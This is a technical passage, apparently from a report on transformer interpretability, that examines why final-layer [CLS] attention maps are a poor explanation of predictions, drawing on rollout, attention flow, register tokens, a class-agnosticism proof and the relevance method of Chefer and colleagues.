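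Their results for the last layer's [CLS] row are directly relevant to FinAtt. Under standard attention, [SEP] was one of the two token types with the highest weights in four of the five tasks. With effective attention, it lost that prominence in every task except SST-2, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight and punctuation lost it. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, much like the sentiment example in this report. Short inputs leave few free directions, which may be why the correction changed so little there. [CLS] kept its weight in all tasks, although Brunner and colleagues had expected otherwise from a single example, and Kobayashi and colleagues found its contribution small.

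Effective attention is therefore a better guide to what affects the head's output, but computing it requires a decomposition for each of BERT-base's 144 heads. It also does not address the fourth premise, because it scores positions without accounting for what the vectors at those positions represent.

### What earlier layers have mixed

Suppose an image has two patches, a and b, and an earlier layer replaces each patch's vector with an equal mixture of the two. In the last layer, [CLS] gives the positions of a and b weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Patch a then contributes 0.9 × 0.5 through its own position and 0.1 × 0.5 through b's, for a total of 0.5, and patch b contributes the other 0.5. The attention map shows a ratio of nine to one, although [CLS] receives equal amounts from both patches. This error comes from the earlier mixing, not from the value vectors, so correcting the weight at each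 position would not remove it.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in a pre-trained BERT-base on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. They computed the gradient of each vector inside the network with respect to every input token, and defined a token's share in the vector as the length of its gradient divided by the sum of all the gradients' lengths. The median share of the token that started at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors depended more on some other token than on their own.

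These figures are less damaging than they look. The examples averaged 58 tokens, so a share of 10.7% is about six times the roughly 2% each token would get from an equal division. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from its final vector, and it picked the right one from the input's tokens 93% of the time. So the vector at "tedious" can still identify the word, even if most of its content comes from the rest of the review. The mixing was also mostly local, with the nearest neighbours contributing the most. An attention map that highlights "tedious" in "a tedious second half" may therefore still locate the right phrase, even if it is wrong about the word.

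Gradient shares are only a local approximation, but in both measurements the premise becomes less accurate with depth. FinAtt uses the layer whose input vectors have been mixed the most.

### Background patches that store other information

Some patches of a Vision Transformer lose almost all connection to the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found isolated bright spots in plain background regions of attention maps. The spots appeared in models trained with labels (DeiT-III), with captions (OpenCLIP) and with neither (DINOv2), but not in the original DINO. The clean object outlines that helped popularise attention maps came from DINO, which is therefore unrepresentative of the models people now use.

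The spots coincide with patch vectors that are about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patches had these long vectors. They stood out from around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Among DINOv2 models, only the three largest sizes had them, but OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them at the Base size too. They occur where a patch looks much like its neighbours, for example in a clear sky.

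Darcet and colleagues tested what these vectors contain. A linear model predicted a patch's position correctly from 41.7% of normal vectors and 22.8% of long ones. The mean distance between the predicted and correct positions was 0.79 for normal vectors and 5.09 for long ones. Reconstructing the patch's pixels was also harder from long vectors. But long vectors were far better for classifying the whole image from a single patch. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% from a long vector, 17.1% from a normal one and 87.3% from [CLS]. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network discards the content of redundant patches and uses their positions to store information about the whole image.

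A large weight on [SEP] in BERT moves little information, but a large weight on one of these patches of sky may move a lot, and that information may be about the aircraft. In that case the third premise could still hold, but the fourth would fail, so the bright spot would be in the wrong place.

Such patches also make the rest of the map hard to see. If two of them receive a weight of 0.2 each, and the other 194 patches share the remaining 0.6 equally, each of the 194 has a weight of about 0.003. On a colour scale from zero to the maximum weight, those patches are at about 1.5% of full brightness, so the map looks like two bright dots on a dark background.

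As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues propose adding a few learned vectors, called registers, to the input next to [CLS] and discarding them at the end. The network can store global information in these registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, and they used four in most experiments. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III and rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. On one benchmark, the score of a method that finds objects from a model's patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, but it fell slightly with OpenCLIP.

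Registers require training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to the activations of particular neurons and instead edits those activations in an already trained model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the question across architectures, counting the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers under this definition, so the comparison must be based on how they differ from the other vectors, not on how many there are.

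A FinAtt map of a model with registers is cleaner, and each patch token is more likely to represent the content of its own patch. The map is not necessarily more complete, because it has to omit any weight that [CLS] places on the registers, just as it omits the weight that [CLS] places on itself. [CLS] may take information from the registers that they collected from the patches in earlier layers.

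### Rollout and flow

One can try to correct for mixing by tracing the attention weights back through all the layers to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow.

Both begin by adding the skip connection to the weights. If $W_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, they use

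$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I .$$

Half of each new vector thus comes from attention and half from the old vector at the same position. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers:

$$\tilde{A} = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1 .$$

To get the entry of $\tilde{A}$ for [CLS] and patch $j$, multiply the weights along each route from the patch to [CLS], then add up these products over all the routes.

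Flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input position, it computes the largest amount that could flow between [CLS] and that position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow takes the minimum of the weights along a route, whereas rollout multiplies them.

The two-patch example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose [CLS] attends only to itself in the first layer, while a and b each split their attention equally between a and b. In the second layer, [CLS] attends to a with weight 0.9 and to b with weight 0.1. With the skip connection, the vector at a after the first layer counts as 75% a and 25% b, and the vector at b counts as 25% a and 75% b.

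| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Product of the matrices without skip connection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Rollout | 0.35 | 0.15 | 70% |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.30 | 62.5% |

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb of a sentence should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets …", with 96% accuracy. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the mean rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's [CLS] weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. When they used gradients to measure importance instead, the correlations were 0.46 for the [CLS] weights, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

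This is fairly direct evidence against FinAtt for that model. But the first layer's weights alone reached 0.69 on the replacement test, almost as much as rollout. In the first layer, each position still represents only its own word, and that seems to have been enough in this small model. The advantage of rollout and flow over the last layer's weights also shrank in a more realistic setting. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. If gradients are a fair standard, none of the three explains much there.

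Rollout corrects the fourth premise, but to do so it assumes the third in every layer. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) point out in *LIG* that it uses only attention weights and ignores both the size of the value vectors and the feed-forward part of each layer. If a sink receives a weight of 0.8 and contributes almost nothing, rollout still assigns it 80% of what attention moves, and it repeats the error in each layer where this happens. Rollout also assumes that attention and the skip connection contribute equally. Where the skip connection far outweighs attention, as in some of the models of Böhle and colleagues, rollout would show mixing that had hardly occurred. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, and does not claim to describe the exact changes in the network's vectors.

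These errors can be visible. Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, applied rollout to a ViT that detects breast cancer metastases in images of lymph nodes. A pathologist who examined the maps found that they marked some tumour cells but also had bright dots scattered over uninformative background. Adding the skip connection made the dots worse, although it improved the scores on perturbation tests. The dots resemble those Darcet and colleagues describe, and rollout would pass on any such spots from the layers it multiplies. But a common cause is only a plausible guess without measurements of this model's patch vectors.

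Flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of positions multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *AtMan* (2023) described flow as too computationally demanding for large language models. It adapted rollout to models that generate text and found large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that such a mask would bias both rollout and flow, though they expected the bias to be towards the earliest tokens.

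### Flow and Shapley values

Unlike FinAtt, Flow has a theoretical argument in its favour, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. The players join one at a time, and each receives the average increase in the payoff when they join, taken over all possible orders. Among other things, the rule guarantees that a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing and that two players with identical effects receive the same amount, which are both sensible requirements for an explanation.

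Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that attention flows are Shapley values if the players are positions in one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They also proved that raw attention weights are not Shapley values, except in the degenerate case where every player receives the same attention. The proof scores each player by the total attention it receives. When a position attends to others, the weights it distributes sum to 1, so adding it to any group raises the total attention by exactly 1, and its Shapley value would be 1 however much attention it received. A similar argument rules out rollout. The theorem therefore does not support a FinAtt map, even though flow uses the same weights.

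How much the proof supports attention flow as an explanation depends on whether its payoff, total flow, is worth explaining. Total flow is a property of the attention graph. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take it to reflect the model's confidence but acknowledge that it does not reflect whether the prediction is correct. Their proof also computes the flow once, for the whole graph, and does not reroute it when a player leaves. Each player therefore adds the same amount to every group, so averaging over the orders in which players join does not change the result.

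Any list of scores is a set of Shapley values in this sense, because one can define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. This works even for the [CLS] row, and the impossibility proof would not apply because it assumes a different payoff. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) calls the correspondence "trivial" for its own version of flow, and says the original version may violate the equal-treatment requirement because it can divide the flow unequally between two positions.

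Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that raw attention weights are not Shapley values. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, they define a new payoff that combines the weights with the gradients of one class's logit. They note that the resulting scores are faithful to the model only as far as the payoff captures the model's behavior.

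## What it means that attention is not class-specific

The fifth premise is that what [CLS] takes from a position counts in favour of the class one wants to explain. Even if the other four premises were true and each weight measured exactly how much [CLS] took from one patch, the map would not show whether the patch made "dog" more or less likely. Chefer and colleagues describe raw attention and rollout as "class-agnostic by definition". That claim is stronger than any experiment could support, so it needs a proof.

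### Definition and proof

Write $M(x, c)$ for the map that an explanation method returns for input $x$ and class $c$. The method is class-agnostic if

$$M(x, c) = M(x, c') \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every pair of classes } c, c'.$$

It is class-specific if the map differs between two classes for at least one input.

FinAtt is not class-specific because the last layer computes its attention weights before the classifier applies any class's weight vector $w_c$, and the classifier does not change them afterward. The formula for FinAtt therefore contains the input and the layers' parameters, but neither $c$ nor $w_c$, so an input's maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical.

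The same proof covers rollout and attention flow, since both use only the network's attention matrices. It also covers two corrections to the attention weights. The contribution lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues use the value and output matrices, and effective attention uses the value matrix, but neither uses $w_c$. Correcting for short value vectors and for mixing in earlier layers therefore still gives only one map per image.

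All of these maps would also stay the same if someone replaced the classifier. For example, swapping the weight vectors for "cat" and "dog" would swap the two scores for every photograph but leave the attention maps unchanged.

Some class-agnostic methods still use the classifier's output. In *R-Cut*, Niu, Ding and colleagues (2024) mask an image in many ways and weight each mask by how similar the class probabilities for the masked image are to those for the original. They call the resulting map class-specific, but "prediction-specific" would be more accurate. The similarity is computed over all the class probabilities at once, and the formula has no input for a chosen class, so the method is class-agnostic under the definition above. If the network gives "cat" a probability near 1, the map will mostly reflect "cat", and a user cannot request a map for "dog" instead.

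### Methods that take a class and hardly use it

Some other methods take a class as input but return nearly the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues called two forms of LRP "practically class-agnostic" after finding that their perturbation scores hardly changed between the predicted and the labelled class. They observed this on particular networks and images, whereas the result for FinAtt follows from its formula.

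*Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* measures how much the choice of class matters, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each contain objects of different classes. For each photograph, the test produces a map for each of two classes present. It blurs pixels in the order each map gives and records the logit of the first class both times. The score is the advantage of the first class's map over the second's, so a method that ignores the class should score about zero.

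| Method | Advantage of the right class's map |
|---|---|
| Attention map | 0 |
| Partial LRP | 3 |
| Input × gradient | 433 |
| Integrated gradients | 540 |
| Class-discriminative attention map (CDAM) | 739 |

The zero for attention was certain before anyone ran the test, unlike the 3 for partial LRP, a version of LRP that stops at the attention heads.

Chefer and colleagues had written that integrated gradients and gradient × input are class-agnostic at least in practice, but the two methods' scores here, 540 and 433, conflict with that. In the paper that reports these scores, however, the methods' heat maps hardly seem to change when the target changes from a burger to a hot dog. The numerical test may detect differences that are hard to see in a heat map. The networks also differed, since this test used a DINO-trained ViT with a linear classifier. A claim that a method is class-agnostic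 "in practice" therefore needs to specify the model and the test.

### One map for a cat and a dog

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and [CLS] gives weights of 0.5 to the cat patch, 0.4 to the dog patch and 0.1 to the background. Let $s_{j,c}$ be the amount that the value vector at position $j$ would add to the logit of class $c$ if it received a weight of 1. Each logit is then

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, s_{j,c}.$$

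The weight $\alpha_j$ has no index for the class, but the effect $s_{j,c}$ does.

| | Attention weight | Effect on "cat" before weighting | Contribution to "cat" | Effect on "dog" before weighting | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat patch | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | −2 | −1.0 |
| Dog patch | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.2 | | 0.6 |

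The network predicts "cat". The attention map ranks the cat patch first for both classes, although the cat patch lowers the dog logit by 1.0. Even for "cat", the patch that the map ranks second counts against the prediction.

If we delete the cat patch and leave the pre-softmax scores of the other two patches unchanged, the attention weights become 0.8 for the dog patch and 0.2 for the background. The dog logit rises from 0.6 to 3.2. Someone who read the attention map as an explanation of "dog" would have expected the logit to fall.

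Correcting for the length of the value vectors would not help. If we treat each patch's pair of effects as its whole vector, (4, −2) and (−2, 4) both have a length of about 4.47. The weighted lengths are then 2.24 for the cat patch and 1.79 for the dog patch. The order is the same as before, and there is still no sign to show whether a patch raises or lowers a class's score.

The example leaves out the skip connection, the earlier layers, the last feed-forward part and the final normalisation. It uses a single head, gives no weight to [CLS] itself, and assumes that each position still represents its own patch. These simplifications set aside the problems with the first four premises, so the remaining error comes from the fifth. In a real network the patches' effects would not simply add up, because the feed-forward part is non-linear and the effect of one patch can depend on the others. But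 even with the missing parts restored, the formula for the attention weights would not include a class.

Under the same simplifications, the contributions to a class are proportional to the attention weights only if every position has the same positive effect, $s_{j,c} = k$. Since the weights sum to 1, the logit is then $k$, however [CLS] distributes its attention. An attention map therefore matches the exact shares of support only where moving attention from one patch to another would not change the score. The map can rank the patches correctly under weaker conditions, for example if all the effects are positive and the patches with larger weights also have larger effects. Whether a trained network meets that condition depends on its value vectors and its classifier, which the map does not show.

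### Which explanations contain the classifier's weights

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exact or approximate formulas for several explanations of the same small model. It classifies reviews as positive or negative with one attention layer, whose [CLS] output goes to a linear classifier. The score $f$ is above zero for a positive review. For a single head,

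$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\, W_\ell\, v_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$, $v_t$ is its value vector and $W_\ell$ contains the classifier's weights. With several heads, the model averages their scores. The attention explanations are the mean or the maximum of $\alpha_t$ over the heads, and $W_\ell$ appears in neither.

It does appear in the gradient. If $e_t$ is the vector of word $t$ when it enters the layer, $q$ is the query of [CLS] and $d$ is its length, the gradient for one head is

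$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^\top q ,$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. A small change to a word has two effects. It changes the word's value vector, which gives the first term. It also changes the word's key and so its attention weight, which gives the second. The second effect is small if the word's value vector is close to the average that [CLS] already takes in. Multiplying the gradient by $e_t$ turns the first term into $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, which is the same kind of weighted contribution as in the cat and dog example.

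The third explanation is LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The coefficient of a word is its score in the explanation. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that the coefficient for one head is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\right),$$

where $h$ marks the attention weight and value vector of the placeholder at the same position. Apart from the factor of 3/2, this is what the word contributes minus what the placeholder would contribute. If $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the classifier cancels whatever the word contributes, and the size of $\alpha_t$ no longer affects the coefficient. An attention map could still show that word as the brightest in the text.

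An explanation can contain the classifier's weights and still not be class-specific. The score for "negative" in this model is $-f$, so switching from "positive" to "negative" reverses the sign of the gradient. But many people reduce the gradient to one number per word by taking its length, which is the same for both classes.

| Explanation | Contains the classifier's weights | Same scores for "positive" and "negative" |
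|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum attention weight | No | Yes |
| Length of the gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Yes | No, the signs reverse |
| LIME | Yes | No, the signs reverse |

In Lopardo and colleagues' example sentence, all the methods give "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input mark a negative contribution. Only the two attention maps rank "popular" first.

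The model has no skip connections or feed-forward part, so the formulas for the gradient and LIME would be different for BERT. Lopardo and colleagues also warn that the close relation between gradients and attention weights may not hold in deeper models. The attention map still does not contain $W_\ell$ in these models, because the earlier proof applies to any number of layers.

### How labels still influence the map

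A class-agnostic map can still be closely related to classes. The definition compares two classes for the same input and doesn't cover how maps differ between inputs. During training with labels, the error signal passes back through the classifier to the query and key matrices of every layer, so the labels help determine where [CLS] attends. For example, a network trained to recognise dog breeds may learn to attend to dogs and ignore lawns. Its maps for photographs of dogs could then fall on the dogs, and someone who saw many of these maps might learn to guess the predictions from them.

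This correlation between the map and the predicted class may be strong, but it doesn't show that the highlighted patches supported the prediction. In the cat and dog example, the model could have learned to attend from [CLS] to both animals because both help separate the classes, one by raising a class's score and the other by lowering it.

A class-agnostic attention map could still be an accurate record of what [CLS] took in, even though it doesn't show which class each part of the input supported. If the first four premises held, such a record would be useful. It could show, for instance, that [CLS] drew heavily on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, and a doctor would want to know that whichever diagnosis the stamp favoured.

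### Does it matter when there is only one object?

An attention map that is the same for every class may seem harmless, because many photographs in classification datasets show one labelled object and people usually ask only about the class that the network predicted. Kibria and Lafond (2026) make a version of this argument in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, where they use rollout on CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They write that class-agnostic maps remain informative about spatial focus because each image contains a single labelled object. They also use a second method that includes the gradient of the target logit.

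Results in *There is More to Attention* give the argument some support. The paper compares RFEM, a filtered form of rollout, with a version that multiplies the attention weights by the gradients of one class. The scores below compare the effect of masking the most relevant regions first with the effect of masking the least relevant first. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | RFEM, without class | RFEM, with class |
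|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8.05 | 8.33 |
| MexCulture (Mexican buildings) | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| SALICON (scenes with several objects) | 0.075 | 0.30 |

On ImageNet, where most photographs show one main object, adding the class raised the score by only about 3%. The class-agnostic version also outscored some class-specific methods on ImageNet, including that of Chefer and colleagues. On SALICON, adding the class quadrupled the score. But it also raised the score by more than 40% on MexCulture, where the images show single objects too. The averages for ImageNet and MexCulture are only a rough guide because scores vary widely between images.

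A map that is not class-specific can therefore do well at locating an object. But one object can contain evidence for different classes. A bird may have a beak typical of one species and a wing typical of another, and a classifier with 200 species has to weigh the two. An attention map that covers the bird correctly does not show which parts supported the predicted species and which counted against it.

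The omission is most serious in tasks with two classes, where evidence for one class is usually evidence against the other. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* reports an experiment on lung-scan images cropped around 443 benign and 411 malignant nodules. A fine-tuned ViT classified 85% of the test images correctly, and its attention maps almost always highlighted the nodule, whether it was benign or malignant. A doctor can already see from the crop where the nodule is, but needs to know which of its features the network treated as signs of malignancy.

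The same paper also provides evidence that real classifiers count some regions against a class. On photographs with several objects, its class-specific scores for the wrong class were negatively correlated with the effect of blurring on the right class's logit. According to the paper, this is probably because pixels that support one class count against the other. The negative contributions in the cat and dog example are therefore not just a result of the numbers chosen.

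The objection also depends on the assumption that nobody needs to ask about another class. When a network mistakes a dog for a cat, people want to know both what supported "cat" and what kept the network from predicting "dog", but they have only one attention map for both questions.

### Models in which the class enters earlier

The proof only holds if the network computes its attention weights before any class enters the calculation. Some designs change that order, while others seem to change it but don't.

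A language model that predicts the next token is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the same attention weights at the last position contribute to the logits of "Paris", "London" and every other token. FinAtt is therefore class-agnostic here too, with the last position in place of [CLS]. The model computes a new row of weights after it adds a token to the text, but that row belongs to the next prediction. The translation system of Bahdanau and colleagues likewise computed the attention map for each output word before choosing the word, so all the candidates for that word shared the same map.

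Xu, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-class Token Transformer for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, really do change the order. Their model, MCTformer, replaces the single [CLS] with one token per class. The score of class $c$ is the average of the $D$ numbers in the final vector $T_c$ of that class's own token:

$$y(c) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} T_{c,j}.$$

The "cat" token and the "dog" token have different queries, so they have different rows of attention weights. The row for class $c$ gives a map $M(x,c)$ that can change with the class. Xu and colleagues average these rows over the last few layers, and *MCTformer+* (2023), a later version of the model, does the same.

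In the cat and dog example, both classes shared the attention weights and differed in the effects $s_{j,c}$. In MCTformer, by contrast, each class score is the plain average of the numbers in its class token, so a given value vector has the same direct effect on any class whose token attends to it. If we ignore the feed-forward part, the last layer can treat two classes differently only through their attention weights.

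Xu and colleagues point out that simply adding tokens to a ViT would not work, because the extra tokens would have no specific meaning. Their scoring rule gives each token its own label during training. Hanna and Borth (2025), in *Know Your Attention Maps*, use a similar design, but at each training step they also randomly choose half of the tokens for classes absent from the image and set their final vectors to zero. Without this zeroing, the maps tended to have accurate shapes but the wrong classes.

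Even a well-trained class token does not make the fifth premise true. The class tokens in MCTformer also attend to one another, so the "cat" token can receive information about the image through the "dog" token, a route that the patch map omits. Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that lowers the cat score can still be bright in the cat map. The attention matrices also become much larger with many classes. For ImageNet, a ViT-Base would need 1,000 class tokens beside its 196 patches, which would make each matrix about 37 times as large.

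Cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, is another possible exception. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a survey of ways to adapt Grad-CAM, lists cross-attention maps in models of images and text as a separate variant. If the word "cat" provides the query and the image patches provide the keys, replacing "cat" with "dog" can change the weights, so the map is class-specific if we count the word as the class. But if the model has to answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Is there a cat?", the word "cat" is part of the input, and both answers share one map.

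Some object detectors use a set of learned queries, each of which is used to detect one object and then receives a score for every class. The attention maps differ between queries, which can help to separate the cat from the dog in a photograph, but for any one query, the same attention weights contribute to both the "cat" and "dog" scores. Naming the classes in text does not make image attention class-specific if the text is used only after that attention is computed. CLIP, for example, processes the image and the text separately and then compares the two resulting vectors, so its image attention is the same for every caption.

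For a self-supervised model such as DINO, the map is $M(x)$, and the question of class-specificity arises only once someone adds a classifier. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* trained a linear classifier on the [CLS] vector of a frozen DINO network, reaching 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The attention maps were the same before and after this training, and the labels had not influenced DINO's weights even indirectly. Different heads in DINO do attend to different objects, but Xu and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to match a head to a class.

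These cases show that "attention is not class-specific" is too broad, since it is false of MCTformer. Other common wordings are too weak. Jo (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, writes that raw attention often leads to explanations with "limited class discriminability", but for a standard ViT and a fixed image, raw attention has no class discriminability at all. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class, which is a different claim and is true even of MCTformer. An accurate version has to mention the order of computation. If a transformer computes its final-layer attention weights before the class to be explained enters the calculation, its final-layer attention map for a given input is the same for every class.

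## Adding the class to attention: the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf and later ones

A map can depend on the class only if its formula contains something computed from that class's logit. One such quantity is the gradient of the logit with respect to each attention weight, which backpropagation computes. Another is the relevance that LRP assigns to each attention weight by propagating relevance back from the logit. Chefer and colleagues multiply the two in every layer and use the product in place of the attention weights in rollout.

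### From one logit to a map

To explain class $t$, the method gives the logit of $t$ a relevance of 1 and every other logit a relevance of 0, then passes the relevance backward. At a layer with learned weights, input $j$ contributes $x_j w_{ji}$ to neuron $i$. The method divides the neuron's relevance only among the inputs with positive contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(x_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_{j'} (x_{j'} w_{j'i})^+}\, R_i ,$$

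where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its inputs contributed 4, 2 and −3, they receive 4, 2 and 0. The usual LRP rule assumes activations that are never negative, but transformers use a non-linear function, GELU, that can return negative values.

Skip connections and attention need separate treatment because they combine two computed quantities, whereas an ordinary layer combines one computed quantity with fixed weights. At a skip connection, the relevance scores can become very large. Suppose one entry of the old vector is 100 and attention adds −99, so the result is 1. If the result has relevance 1, dividing it proportionally gives 100 to the skip connection and −99 to attention. These scores still sum to 1, but the individual scores can keep growing rapidly over several layers.

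A proportional rule doubles the total relevance at the matrix product $AV$. The output is proportional to each factor when the other is fixed, so the rule gives the full relevance to $A$ and again to $V$.

Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one normalisation. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the sums of relevance that the two quantities would receive, and let $S$ be the relevance to divide between them. They rescale the scores so that the sums become

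$$\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,S \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|S_v|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,S .$$

In the matrix product, $A$ and $V$ then each get half of the relevance. At the skip connection in the example, the two sides each get about 0.50. The numbers stay small, but the −99 now has positive relevance even though it worked against the result.

Each attention matrix $A^{(b)}$ now has a matrix of relevance scores, $R^{(n_b)}$, of the same size. Ordinary backpropagation adds a matrix of gradients, $\nabla A^{(b)} = \partial y_t / \partial A^{(b)}$, which gives the rate at which the logit $y_t$ would change with each attention weight. The method combines them as

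$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(n_b)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)}\,\bar{A}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(B)} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, $\mathbb{E}_h$ for the average over heads, and $I$ for the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection. Block 1 is the last layer. In the same notation, rollout is

$$\hat{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(1)}\,\hat{A}^{(2)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(B)} .$$

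Abnar and Zuidema's version multiplies both terms by 0.5, which changes only the overall scale. The [CLS] row of $C$ gives the patch scores, and the remaining steps are the same as for FinAtt. The scores depend on the class through $\nabla A^{(b)}$ and $R^{(n_b)}$, neither of which appears in rollout.

### The cat and the dog again

The photograph with a cat and a dog shows what the product does. The cat patch had an effect of 4 on "cat" and −2 on "dog", and the dog patch had the reverse. In this simplified model, the gradient of the logit of class $c$ with respect to $\alpha_j$ is the effect $s_{j,c}$. If we treat each patch's pair of effects as its value vector, the relevance of the weight is half of the patch's share of the logit, $\alpha_j s_{j,c} / (2\,\text{logit}_c)$. The product is then

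$$\frac{\alpha_j\, s_{j,c}^2}{2\,\text{logit}_c}.$$

| | Attention weight | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat patch | 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Dog patch | 0.4 | 0.67 | 5.33 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The map now changes with the class, and the correct animal ranks first each time. But the dog patch gets a positive score for "cat", although it lowers that logit by 0.8. Its gradient and relevance are both negative, so their product is positive and is kept when negative values are removed. In a deep network, the gradient and relevance may not have the same sign, but the example shows that the formula does not always exclude evidence against the class.

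### Results on photographs and film reviews

Chefer and colleagues compared the methods on a ViT-Base using the ImageNet perturbation and segmentation tests. They also tested reduced versions of their own method. The scores below are percentages, and the perturbation scores use maps for the predicted class.

| Method | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Segmentation, mean intersection over union (higher is better) |
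|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention (FinAtt) | 45.55 | 23.99 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 40.82 |
| LRP back to the pixels | 43.49 | 41.94 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 57.94 |
| New method | 54.16 | 17.03 | 61.95 |
| New method, last layer only | 52.43 | 18.01 | 59.93 |
| New method, attention weights in place of gradients | 52.88 | 18.23 | 59.88 |

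The new method has the best score in every column. Grad-CAM and full LRP both start from a chosen class but did worse than FinAtt on all three tests, so starting from a class does not by itself make a map better.

For text, they fine-tuned BERT on 1,600 film reviews and made maps for 200 others. At every cut-off, the new method's maps agreed best with the passages that people had highlighted. In the appendix, Chefer and colleagues point out that partial LRP's failure to distinguish between classes raises its score on this test. People mark whole sentences, and partial LRP highlights both the positive and the negative words in a sentence, which improves the match.

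The appendix also has an example where separating the classes makes a map match a person's marking less well. BERT's tokenizer splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the new method assigned the two halves to opposite classes. A person would mark the whole word as negative, but the map may well describe the network correctly.

### How much of the improvement comes from the class

Rollout is class-agnostic and partial LRP is practically so, yet both close more than half of the gap between FinAtt and the new method on every test. Rollout closes 88% of the gap in negative perturbation, 57% in positive perturbation and 58% in segmentation. Partial LRP closes 57%, 63% and 74%. On these tests, then, FinAtt's lack of class information explains only part of its deficit.

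Partial LRP is the more informative comparison because it uses the same layer as FinAtt. It replaces each attention weight with the weight's relevance, which also depends on the value vectors and on how much each head affects the output. That change alone improves on FinAtt by 4.94 points in negative perturbation, 4.35 in positive perturbation and 11.57 in segmentation. The last-layer version of the new method, which adds gradients and the new propagation rules, improves each result by at most 2 more points. So ignoring the value vectors and averaging the heads equally seem to have worsened FinAtt's results more than ignoring the class did.

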